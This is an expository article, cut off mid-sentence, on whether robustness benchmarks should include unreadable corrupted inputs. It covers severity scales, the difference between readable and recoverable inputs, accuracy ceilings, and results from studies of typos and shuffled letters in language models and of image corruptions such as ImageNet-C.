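# Unreadable noise in robustness tests: does it measure realistic failure?

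## What a score on corrupted inputs is meant to show

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs get worse. People make typos, cameras shake and microphones pick up traffic, and a model that does well on clean test inputs may do badly on inputs with flaws like these. To measure the effect, researchers take a test with known answers, deliberately corrupt the questions or pictures, run the model on both versions and count the extra errors. A set of corrupted items with a fixed scoring rule is called a robustness benchmark.

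The damage can range from light to so heavy that a person could not read the text or make out the picture. Researchers disagree about whether such heavily damaged items belong in a benchmark. Their disagreement is about *validity*, which is whether a score supports the claim someone makes from it. Here, the claim is about how the model will fail in real use.

### One question at four severities

Here is a small arithmetic question, first clean and then with three amounts of damage.

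| Severity | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Maria baked twelve muffins and sold nine. How many muffins remain? |
| One typo | Maria baked twelve mufifns and sold nine. How many muffins remain? |
| One typo in every word | Mraia bakde twevle mufifns adn slod nien. Hwo mnay muffisn reamin? |
| Every word's letters shuffled | Iaram dekab eltvew fnsimuf nad dlos enin. Woh ynam sufmifn nimera? |

The right answer is 3 in every row. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to an input, such as these typos and shuffles, or blur and background noise in other media. Work on images often calls this "corruption". *Severity* is how strong the perturbation is. For text, a severity scale has to reflect both the share of words damaged and how badly each word is damaged. The share goes from none to one in eleven to all eleven, but it is the same in the last two rows, even though the last is plainly worse.

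An input is *readable* if most adults get its meaning at roughly normal reading speed or, for a picture, recognise the object at a glance. The first two rows are readable, the third is borderline, and the fourth almost certainly is not. The fourth is still *recoverable*, because it determines the right answer whether or not a person can find it quickly. "Eltvew" can only be "twelve" and "enin" can only be "nine". "Nimera" could be "remain", "marine" or "airmen", but only one of those makes a sensible question. A patient person with a pencil will reach the answer, 3. If every letter were replaced with an x, the item would no longer be recoverable, and neither a person nor a machine could do better than guess.

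An *answer-preserving* perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged and still derivable. Even light damage can fail this test. The letters i and o are adjacent on an English keyboard, so a single slip can turn "sold nine" into "sold none". The question is still perfectly readable, but its correct answer is now 12, while the answer key still has 3. A model that answers 12 has read the question correctly but is marked wrong. The shuffled row is the opposite case, since it is unreadable but keeps its original answer.

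Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) put the same requirement in statistical notation in *LAION-C*, an image benchmark. They want P(X) to change while P(Y|X) stays the same, where X is the input and Y is the correct label. This means that the pictures look different, but the correct label for a given picture stays the same.

An input is *out-of-distribution* only relative to a particular collection of inputs, which is sometimes the model's training data and sometimes the inputs it receives in use. For a language model trained on web text, a question with one typo is ordinary by both standards. A fully shuffled question is very unlike what users type, but the training data may have included many word puzzles.

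Whether a perturbation is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. Blurred and noisy photographs were out-of-distribution for models trained only on the curated photographs of ImageNet. Li and colleagues argue that they no longer are for models trained on LAION, a vast collection scraped from the web that already contains such pictures. They checked this partly with a standard measure of distance between two image collections, based on features extracted by a neural network. The distance from LAION to the older blurred and noisy test images was about 40, against about 70 to their own new ones. They got the larger distance by making their distortions highly artificial, for instance by rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. Such images are out-of-distribution for models trained on LAION, but most cameras will never produce them.

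A *human baseline* is people's measured score on the same damaged items, under stated conditions of time and help. On the shuffled muffin question, people with five seconds each would presumably score very differently from people with ten minutes and a dictionary. Li and colleagues measured a baseline for quick recognition. Their 19 participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and 2 more seconds to click on one of 16 categories, with a cash bonus for good performance.

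### From accuracy to a robustness score

If A₀ is the model's accuracy on clean items and Aₛ is its accuracy at severity s, the drop at that severity is A₀ − Aₛ. The single number for the whole benchmark can be either the average of Aₛ over all the damaged levels or the average drop, which is A₀ minus that average.

Suppose there are twenty questions like Maria's, each at the four severities in the table above, and two invented models.

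| | Clean | One typo | Typo in every word | Letters shuffled | Average over damaged levels | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 2 (10%) | 56.7% | 38.3 points |
| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | 56.7% | 38.3 points |

The models tie on both summary numbers, but the choice between them still matters for a homework website. Model A handles common typing mistakes well and does very badly on anagrams, whereas Model B's accuracy drops after a single typo but it does surprisingly well on anagrams. Without the shuffled level, Model A averages 80% and Model B averages 65%. A *severity curve* shows this difference because it plots accuracy against severity instead of giving one average score.

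The average also obscures how much of the score could come from guessing. If the questions were multiple choice with four options, guessing would score about 25% even if the question were a row of x's. A model that scores 25% on the hardest level has therefore shown no ability there, and a drop from 95% to 25% is the largest we would expect from a model that guesses when it can't read the question.

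### Where the practice came from

Speech researchers had shared test sets of noisy audio by 2000. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) ran an early systematic test for written language in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They damaged transcripts of talks in French, German and Czech, then fed them to systems that translate into English.

They used four kinds of artificial errors, illustrated with the word "noise". The first swaps two neighbouring letters inside the word (nosie), the second shuffles all but the first and last letters (nisoe), the third shuffles all the letters (iones), and the fourth replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard (noide). They also collected real human errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' writing, and replaced each word with a recorded misspelling wherever they had one.

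BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation, and higher is better. On French, a system that builds up each word from its letters scored 42.54 on clean text. Real misspellings lowered its score to 17.42, one letter swap per word to 10.52, shuffling the middle letters to 9.71, one wrong key per word to 8.26, and shuffling all the letters to 1.71.

The recorded misspellings covered only about 41% of the words in the French test text, whereas the keyboard errors affected every word. Because the conditions differ in severity as well as in the kind of error, these figures don't show that real errors do less harm than artificial ones.

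Belinkov and Bisk called the full shuffle "a particularly extreme case" and included it for completeness. They offer little evidence about how well people read fully shuffled text. They cite psychological work on reading jumbled words, and they gave one scrambled German passage to one native speaker, who translated it without trouble, but that passage had its first and last letters largely in place. There is no human score to compare with the score of 1.71 on fully shuffled text.

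Belinkov and Bisk also trained translation systems on damaged text. The French system trained on words with fully shuffled letters scored 39.73 BLEU on text damaged the same way, nearly as good as on clean text. On real misspellings it scored 16.63, slightly below the system trained only on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 of the real German errors by hand and found that 34% came from how words sound and another 32% were missing letters. None of their four kinds of artificial damage directly imitates either type of error.

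### ImageNet-C and its five levels

For images, the model that later benchmarks copied is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied fifteen types of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which are different patterns of random speckle
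- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five preset severities, which makes 75 combinations. Networks are not supposed to train on any of these combinations, since the aim is to measure how they handle unfamiliar damage.

Hendrycks and Dietterich count errors where the muffin example counted correct answers, and they add a correction for difficulty. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. They therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on the same images. For network f and corruption type c, with E for the error rate at severity s, the Corruption Error is

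$$CE_c^f = \left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f\right) \Big/ \left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}\right)$$

The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average over the fifteen corruption types, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Relative mCE first subtracts each network's error on clean inputs from its error at every severity level, so it measures only the increase in error caused by corruption.

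Corruption Error and the relative score can rank networks differently, as the results for Gaussian noise show. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and, averaged over the five levels, 88.6% of noisy ones. ResNet-50, a later and better network, gets 23.9% of clean images wrong and has a Corruption Error of 80, or about 71% of noisy images wrong. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on both, but its error rate rises by 47 points from clean to noisy images, compared with 45 for AlexNet, so its relative score is 104, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Over all fifteen corruption types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a Relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate in those years but that robustness itself had barely changed.

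Dividing by AlexNet's result does not protect these scores from impossible items. If a corruption level were so severe that every network got every image wrong, each network's drop in accuracy would equal its clean accuracy, which is 76.1 points for ResNet-50 and 56.5 for AlexNet. The ratio would be about 135%, so ResNet-50 would look a third more fragile than AlexNet only because it was better on clean photographs. In the plain Corruption Error, the same level would add an equal amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which would pull every network's score towards 100% and make the networks harder to tell apart. These effects make it worth testing whether ImageNet-C has levels anywhere near this severe.

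Hendrycks and Dietterich briefly explain that they use five severity levels because corruptions occur at varying intensities in the world. They show a picture of a frog under increasing impulse noise, remark that the corruptions "can range from negligible to pulverizing", and give this range as a reason to call the assessment comprehensive. They don't report basing the levels on any experiment with people or survey of real photographs.

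Software defines each level with a fixed number. The code library yamle, which includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C programs, sets the standard deviation of Gaussian noise for large images at 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. JPEG quality drops from 25 to 18, 15, 10 and 7. For images of 32 pixels or fewer, the strongest Gaussian noise is 0.10, which is between levels 1 and 2 on the scale for large images.

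Level 3 of one corruption does not do the same amount of damage as level 3 of another. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared damaged pictures with their originals using standard image-quality measures, and found that the gaps between levels were uneven even within a single family of corruptions.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. But their score gives every severity level equal weight. That would match the definition if pulverizing noise were about as common as negligible noise, which seems unlikely.

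*AegisBench* (2026) tests systems that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, using corruptions that range from mild to severe. Its documentation states that these severity levels do not correspond to specific real events.

Designers have since made opposite choices about the hardest level of corruption. Li and colleagues tuned theirs until either people or a contemporary vision model did no better than chance, to leave room for future models to improve. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image, drops ImageNet-C's level 5 because the damage often hides the object, "rendering classification impractical". A low score on such images may reflect a weakness in the model or only that the images had become impossible to classify, and the score alone can't show which.

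## The arguments for and against inputs no one can read

The simplest objection to testing models on questions with every word's letters shuffled is that nobody sends such questions. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave language models school arithmetic problems with the letters shuffled within words. They describe the shuffling as a synthetic stress test with "limited direct practical use". If a homework website never receives fully shuffled questions, they should have no weight in a forecast of how often its model will fail.

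The best argument for testing on unreadable inputs is that software damages text too, not only typists. Software that reads scanned pages can garble nearly every word of a faded fax, and misreading a prescription is dangerous even if such faxes are rare. This is a good reason to test on bad scans, but a weaker reason to test on shuffled letters, which resemble scanning errors about as little as they resemble typing errors.

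Heavily damaged items can also determine which model ranks first. If Model B in the earlier example had solved ten anagrams instead of eight, it would have ranked first despite being worse at handling both kinds of typing mistake.

This is strictly an objection to averaging, and plotting results by severity answers it without removing any items. Leaving severity levels out can also mislead. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared people with image networks over a continuous range of visible damage. It concluded that covering too little of the range can bias the results, and it found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur. But even with a severity curve, people will rank models by a headline number if a benchmark has one, and ImageNet-C has the mCE.

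The most serious objection to unreadable inputs is that their labels may be wrong. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of damaged handwritten digits, started with 31 corruptions and kept 15. It set the severity of each so that models did worse but a person would still see the same digit, and it calls this second condition critical. If a 4 is so blurred that it could equally be a 9, a network that answers 9 has not made an avoidable mistake.

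Other researchers use similar damage because it makes labels doubtful. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) applies corruptions like those in ImageNet-C to study how they create ambiguity and disagreement among classifiers. Disagreement doesn't prove that the original label is wrong, since some classifiers may just be bad at classifying blurred images, but it does mean that someone has to check the label.

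The reply to the objection about labels is that an input may still contain the answer even if a person can't see it. Whether this reply works depends on the difference between a person being able to read the input and the answer being recoverable from it.

### Readable and recoverable

| | Recoverable | Often not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Light typos: "sold nien" | Text that looks normal on screen but has different characters stored underneath, for a machine that receives only the stored characters |
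| Hard to read | Shuffled letters: "dlos enin" | Several letters missing from each word: "Mra bkd tw mfns ad sd ne" |

The missing letters do far more harm than the shuffled ones. "Tw" could be "two", "twelve" or "twenty", and "ne" could be "one" or "nine", so even a careful reader can't tell whether Maria has 1, 3, 11 or 19 muffins left.

Text can differ between the screen and the file without anyone intending it. Some ordinary PDF files display perfectly but turn into gibberish when someone copies the text, because the stored codes don't match the shapes on the screen. A person looking at the page can answer a question about it at once, while a program that receives only the codes may have no usable text. Any claim that such an input is "recoverable" therefore has to specify whether the reader gets the displayed page or the stored codes.

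The mismatch can also cause a model to fail when the question is still recoverable. Zhuo and colleagues tested text that looks normal on screen but whose stored form contains more than the question. Llama3.1-70B, an openly available language model, solved 93.6% of the clean problems but 10.0% of the altered ones, which were readable and recoverable by the definition used here.

### The most that any reader can score

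Recoverability has an exact form. Let x̃ be a damaged input and y a possible answer. Several different questions may turn into the same x̃, so the most that anyone can know is the probability P(y | x̃) that each answer is the right one. A reader who gives the answer y is right with probability P(y | x̃), and the best policy is always to give the likeliest answer. Averaged over all the damaged inputs in the benchmark, this sets a ceiling on accuracy:

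$$\text{accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(y \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

The ceiling applies to people and to any model, current or future. Guessing at random among the candidates doesn't raise the ceiling, because an average of probabilities can't exceed the largest one.

Here is an input that fits two questions:

> Maria baked twelve muffins and sold _i_e. How many muffins remain?

The missing word could be "five" or "nine", so the answer is 7 or 3. If the benchmark contains both originals equally often, the best possible score on this input is 50%. If "nine" is three times as common as "five", a reader can score 75% by always answering 3, while still being unable to read the missing word.

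Suppose 20 of 100 items are even splits like this one and the other 80 are fully recoverable. The ceiling is 80 plus half of 20, or 90%. A model that scores 88% is 2 points below that ceiling, although it is 12 points below 100%.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for ordinary text, but a good reader's score gives a lower bound on the ceiling. If a model solves 40% of a large set of shuffled problems, the ceiling for that set is at least about 40%, whether or not people can read the problems.

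If a public benchmark contains only the "nine" version of Maria's question, a model that memorised the benchmark in training can answer 3 every time and score 100%. That score is within the benchmark's ceiling, because the damaged text has only one answer there. But the ceiling is still 50% for the questions that users might send, and the model's perfect score doesn't show how well it would do on them.

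### How much damage English can absorb

English text tolerates a lot of damage because much of it is predictable. The mathematician Claude Shannon measured this predictability in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the correct letter after each miss. With the space counted as a 27th letter, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%. In a larger experiment, a person who knew the preceding 100 letters guessed the next one on the first try 80 times out of 100. With no preceding text, the best guess is a space, which is right about 18% of the time.

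Shannon calculated from counts like these that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of new information when 100 letters of context are available. A symbol drawn at random from 27 would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits. *Redundancy* is the share of that capacity that spelling, grammar and sense already determine. The bounds imply a redundancy of 73% to 87%, and Shannon's own round figures were one bit per letter and roughly 75%.

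Experiments that use language models in Shannon's guessing game largely confirm his results. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) puts redundancy at around 80% and finds that poetry is harder to predict than children's stories. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) finds that four models were within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context, and that their predictions on web text kept improving up to about 10,000 characters. This suggests that a damaged sentence is easier to repair deep inside a long document than on its own, as it would appear in most benchmark questions.

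A redundancy of 75% doesn't mean that a reader can lose any three letters out of four. Shannon's participants guessed each letter with a perfect copy of all the text before it, which a reader of damaged text doesn't have. Redundancy is also spread unevenly. In Maria's question, "muffins" appears twice and "remain" is easy to guess from the words around it, but nothing else in the question predicts "nine". Without that word, a reader knows only that she probably sold no more than twelve.

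Shuffling loses no letters, so it destroys information only when it makes different words look the same. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted how often this happens in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English in which they found about 1.09 million distinct words. They sorted each word's letters alphabetically, so that every scramble of a word has the same form, and then looked for words that shared a form.

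| | Words that collide | Shared forms | Share of distinct words | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and last letters fixed | 1,372 | 681 | 0.12% | form/from, there/three |
| All letters sorted | 13,904 | 5,703 | 1.27% | who/how, with/whit |

A full shuffle causes about ten times as many collisions because it also moves the first and last letters, which distinguish words such as "who" from "how" and "listen" from "silent". Words of up to three letters can't change while their ends are fixed, and Sperduti and Moreo estimate that these make up about 44% of the corpus. For arithmetic, the worrying collisions involve number words. A full shuffle merges "two" with "tow", "ten" with "net", and "three" with "there".

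The 1.27% is a share of distinct words, so it understates how often a reader meets a collision, since some involve very common words such as "who", "how" and "with". Context usually resolves them. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out colliding words in real sentences and had BERT, an older language model, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time for inner scrambles and 97.0% for full ones. One of its mistakes was choosing "three" over "there" in "could you give me your number there?"

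The rest of the sentence was clean in that test, so the 97% is probably too high for fully shuffled questions, where the neighbouring words are scrambled too. It still seems safe to conclude that most fully shuffled English questions are recoverable and a few are not. The objection about labels is therefore much weaker against shuffled letters than against missing ones, and a designer can search for collisions before releasing the test.

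### Reasons to go past readability

One argument for heavily damaging inputs is that testers can find a model's breaking point only by going past it, just as engineers load a beam until it breaks. If a model scores 90% at the hardest readable level, the test can't show whether its accuracy would collapse with slightly more damage or hold up under much more.

The counterargument is that a severity curve eventually measures the damage to the inputs instead of the model. Once the damage lowers the highest achievable accuracy, every model's accuracy must eventually fall too, and that drop doesn't show which model is weaker. A designer who wants to find the breaking point should keep raising severity while the items remain recoverable and mark the point where they no longer are. The shuffled questions show that human readability is a poor guide to that point.

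There is also no strong reason for the same damage to be hard for both people and language models. People read by recognising familiar word shapes and sequences, whereas a language model receives *tokens*, the short chunks of characters into which software splits its input. Zhuo and colleagues rate text with typos as moderately readable and shuffled text as much less so, but Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized language model, did much worse on the typos. It solved 1.1% of problems with typos in every eligible word and 40.7% with every eligible word shuffled. The typo procedure makes four edits to each chosen word, including a deletion and a substitution, so it destroys letters that shuffling keeps. That may well explain the result, in which case how recoverable the original words were predicted the model's difficulty better than how readable the text was.

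The best answer to this argument is based on what users are entitled to expect. People write for other people to read, so users can fairly complain about a wrong answer to a readable question, but mostly not about a wrong answer to an anagram. The limit of human reading is therefore a reasonable boundary for a test of service quality, though an arbitrary one for a test of ability.

Zhuo and colleagues instead defend their shuffled text as a controlled probe of how models process language. Shuffling changes the order of the letters, but it also makes the software split words into unfamiliar tokens, and either change could confuse the model. They tested the second effect separately by leaving the text clean and changing only the split. With every character as its own token, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4% and Llama3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Splitting words at random places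 lowered each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Unfamiliar tokens alone therefore explain little of the much larger losses on damaged text.

This finding is useful, and nobody could have got it from a leaderboard. But the informative comparison used readable text, which weakens it as a defence of unreadable items. A probe needs two conditions that differ in only one respect, and heavy damage usually changes several things at once. A model may also process an anagram as a puzzle but a typo as a word, in which case findings about how it solves anagrams won't apply to typos.

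### What a score can support

Much of the disagreement goes away once the designer states which claim the score is for, because different claims need different items.

| Claim about the model | Items that can support it |
|---|---|
| How often it fails in ordinary use | Errors like those in real inputs, in realistic proportions |
| Where it breaks down | A series of severities that continues past the model's failure, with some estimate of the ceiling at each |
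| How it processes the input | Matched conditions that differ in one respect, readable or not |
| Whether it withstands deliberate obfuscation | Text that someone has disguised on purpose, which people can often still read |
| Whether it notices that it cannot know | Items with no determinable answer, mixed with items that have one |

Items whose content cannot be recovered are necessary only for testing whether a model notices that it cannot know the answer. In any other test they are a nuisance, because they lower the highest achievable score without providing information about the model.

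Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) come close to such a test in *Noise-Response Calibration*. They propose a check to run before relying on an LLM judge, which is a language model that labels data or grades work in place of people. The user adds increasing noise to the inputs and expects the judge's accuracy to fall. If it doesn't, they argue, the judge may be relying on memorised examples or superficial cues rather than the content.

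Their procedure measures accuracy five times at each noise level and fits a straight line,

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{noise} + \text{error}$$

The judge passes a task only if the slope β₁ is negative and a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out a flat or rising line. For GPT-5-mini, text noise that dropped words, swapped neighbouring letters and added typos significantly lowered accuracy on all four sets of reviews and financial news. Noise in tables of numbers significantly lowered its accuracy in only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 tasks that asked for a numerical prediction.

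A flat line counts as a warning in this protocol but as success in a robustness benchmark. Either reading can be right, depending on the ceiling. A steady score is good while the answer is still recoverable, but once the noise has destroyed the answer, accuracy should fall, and a score that stays high must come from something other than the visible content. Khomiakov and Frellsen don't measure the ceiling, so a flat line in their results could have either meaning. It could also mean that the noise missed the columns that mattered, or that the judge was already doing too badly to get worse.

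They looked for confirmation by running the judge on clean data. Median accuracy was 61.8% on the tasks where noise had made no significant difference and 69.1% on the others, a gap in the direction they predicted. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.6 to +18.6 points, so the true gap could be zero. The protocol is sensible but has little support so far, and they note that their conclusions hold only for the kinds of noise they tried.

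The protocol also requires the judge to answer every item in the format of the labels, so it could not decline even if it detected that an input was unreadable. Khomiakov and Frellsen list an option to decline as future work. Adding one would raise the question of whether declining should ever count as correct.

The best response to the muffin question with "_i_e" in it is that Maria sold five or nine and the text doesn't settle which. If the answer key accepts only 3, this response is marked wrong, while a confident guess is marked right half the time. But if declining to answer counted as correct everywhere, a model that declined every question would score 100%. Credit for declining makes sense only on items with no determinable answer, which a designer can create deliberately from pairs like "five" and "nine". On a shuffled question that a patient reader could solve, declining is a failure,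 though a less serious one than a wrong answer, since the website can ask the user to type the question again.

A scoring rule can account for that difference. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and answering the "five or nine" question breaks even. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%. The right value of c depends on how much harm a mistake does, so it would be higher for prescriptions than for homework. Whatever the value of c, the designer should report how often the model declines at each severity, separately from its accuracy, because a model that declines to answer when text is unreadable can have the same severity curve as one that confidently invents an answer.

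## Stress tests run on models alone

Zhuo and colleagues took their questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems with whole-number answers. They damaged 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the eligible words in each problem and left the instructions before it clean. Only words of three or more letters were eligible. Numbers written as digits stayed intact, but numbers written as words, such as "nine", were eligible.

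They damaged words in two visible ways. Shuffling puts all of a word's letters in random order. The "typo" condition makes four edits in sequence to each chosen word. It deletes a letter from inside the word, replaces a letter with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, swaps two neighbouring letters, and inserts a random letter. "Twelve" might become "twlve", then "tqlve", then "tqvle" and finally "tqvlxe".

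| Eligible words damaged | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 30% shuffled | 91.9% | 71.6% | 79.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 92.0% | 60.5% | 70.3% |
| 70% shuffled | 91.1% | 51.3% | 57.4% |
| 100% shuffled | 90.4% | 40.7% | 35.8% |
| 30% with four typo edits | 74.8% | 48.2% | 62.5% |
| 50% with four typo edits | 61.4% | 29.5% | 42.5% |
| 70% with four typo edits | 45.7% | 12.2% | 23.7% |
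| 100% with four typo edits | 16.0% | 1.1% | 6.9% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons at length before answering, lost only 4 points when every eligible word was an anagram, but almost 20 points when 30% of the words had typos.

### Why the typos did more harm

The "typo" condition is more destructive than the anagram condition, despite its more natural name, because it removes two of each word's original letters and adds two that weren't in the word. The anagram "eltvew" keeps every letter of "twelve", but the typo version, "tqvlxe", has lost the "w" and one "e".

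The noise can make a short word look like a different word, which is worse than making it unreadable. For example, "nine" can become "nie", then "noe", then "one", and the last step adds a random letter to give something like "onke". A reader would probably guess "one" and calculate that Maria has 11 muffins left instead of 3. Some of the fall to 16.0% may therefore come from questions that no longer contain the information needed to answer them. Nobody has estimated the highest achievable score at that noise level, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's result shows only that it is at least about 16%.

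Zhuo and colleagues also tried the four edits one at a time. Deletion lowered accuracy the most and insertion the least, and none lowered it by more than about 40 points. One edit per word is much closer to an ordinary typing mistake than four are.

They conclude that larger models are consistently more robust and that Llama models do worse than the others. Their appendix supports this for some kinds of damage but not for typos. With typos in 30% of words, Qwen3-32B scored 62.0% and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 50.3%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B beat Qwen3-235B at every typo level. With every word shuffled, Qwen3-235B led with 71.6%, ahead of Qwen3-32B with 62.2% and Llama-3.1-70B with 35.8%. If a benchmark combined the two conditions into one score, the ranking of these models would depend on how much weight each condition got.

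Their remaining perturbation inserts invisible characters after each visible one, so the text looks normal on screen. With three invisible characters per visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-70B solved 1.1%. The invisible characters hurt Llama's performance far more than shuffling every word did.

Some of the paper's figures need checking. To test whether longer text makes the damage worse, Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story of varying length before each problem. They write that Qwen3-30B handled shuffled text as well or better with the story added. Their table shows this with up to 70% of words shuffled, but at 100%, accuracy falls from 40.7% without a story to about 1% with a story of any length. The table also gives 3.5% for clean problems with the medium-length story, although the shorter and longer stories give 93.6% and 93.2%. The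 3.5% is almost certainly a misprint, and the 1% scores may be errors too. The main text also gives 57.5% as a score for three invisible characters per visible one, but the appendix, which is the safer source, gives that score for one invisible character.

### Typing errors at lower severities

Four edits per word is near the top of any severity scale. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested lower severities in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*. They built the Human Input-Variation Engine (HIVE), which imitates keyboard mistakes and transcribed speech, and used it to test five openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For two of the models and three benchmarks, they raised the share of words with a keyboard error from 6% to 100%, and the number of edits in each word from one to three.

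Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words had an error. It then fell, and when every word had one, GSM8K accuracy was down 30.5 points for one kind of error and 39.7 for another, probably the two kinds that replace a letter. These drops are close to the 40-point maximum that Zhuo and colleagues found for any single edit, which is reassuring given how different the models were.

Making three edits in 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as making one edit in 50% of them. In a 100-word text, that is 60 edits against 50, so the number of edits can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues think a word with three edits can't be recovered, while a word with one edit stays readable in context. This seems plausible and fits the gap between Zhuo's single edits and the full typo procedure, but Hu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read the words.

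HIVE also compares typos that hit a neighbouring key with typos that produce a random letter. At the same low level of noise, random letters lowered accuracy by 3.61 points on average and neighbouring keys by 3.07. The difference is statistically significant in HIVE's test, but the test treats the 25 results, from five models with five random seeds each, as independent. Results from the same model are likely to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

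Whether an error kept the original letters mattered much more than which wrong key it simulated. When the edits changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered the score by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. A designer who wants realistic typos should therefore get the mix of replacements, swaps and omissions right before refining the choice of wrong keys.

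Hu and colleagues trace the harm to changed tokens. Across 18 perturbations, the share of a question's original tokens that survived correlated at 0.79 with the change in accuracy. But token survival may mostly indicate that the spelling and wording survived. Zhuo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which HIVE also covers, on clean problems split into single characters. Hardly any of the usual tokens survive that treatment, yet accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 86.8%. Shuffling the letters in every word lowered it to 14.0%. For this model at least, breaking up tokens did little harm by itself, and most of the harm came from scrambling the letters.

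The absolute scores in the two papers aren't comparable. Qwen3-8B solved 93.2% of clean problems in Zhuo and colleagues' tests but 78.7% of a smaller sample in Hu and colleagues' tests. One difference is that HIVE's main runs cut answers off after 256 to 512 tokens, while Zhuo and colleagues allowed 20,000 for the models they ran themselves. If a model starts by rewriting the damaged question, a short limit could stop it before it reaches the answer, and that would show up in HIVE's results as harm from the typos.

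### Whether extra reasoning helps

Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with and without it on 164 GSM8K problems:

| Change to the question | Points lost without thinking | Points lost with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letters | 7.3 | 0 (no measurable change) |
| Neighbouring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
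| Casual spoken phrasing | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Spoken question compressed by software | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Thinking recovered almost all of the accuracy lost to typing errors but little or none of the accuracy lost in the spoken versions. The sample is small, though, and the 5-point gain on neighbouring-key errors amounts to about eight problems. In HIVE's main runs, scoring the same clean question twice changed 7.5% of the answers. Hu and colleagues say they trust the order of these results but not the values.

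The larger tests by Zhuo and colleagues had the same result for typos. Thinking mode raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B at every typo level. With 30% of words damaged, for example, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 61.6%. With 70% of words shuffled, thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 76.0% to 88.2%, but with all words shuffled, it lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 58.0%. Zhuo and colleagues don't explain why the effect reversed.

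*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite result for typing errors in a stronger model. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of several tasks, with keyboard noise at a rate of 0.1. Accuracy without noise was nearly the same in the two modes, but in thinking mode the noise lowered average accuracy by 14.7 points, the largest drop of any frontier system in the comparison. GSM8K was the most vulnerable task.

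There is no general rule yet. The models, amounts of noise and tasks all differ, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A developer who measures robustness in one mode should also measure it in the other before making a claim about that mode.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

GPT-4 could already read fully scrambled text in 2023. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the letters in each word of short news items and asked models to restore the original text. They scored the results by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4 reduced the scrambled sentences' distance from the originals by more than 95%. The other models they tested did far worse.

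They also asked multiple-choice questions about the scrambled sentences, with a control that the newer studies lack. In the control, random letters took the place of the real ones, so the sentence no longer contained the answer. Any accuracy that remained had to come from guessing or from what the model already knew. They then calculated

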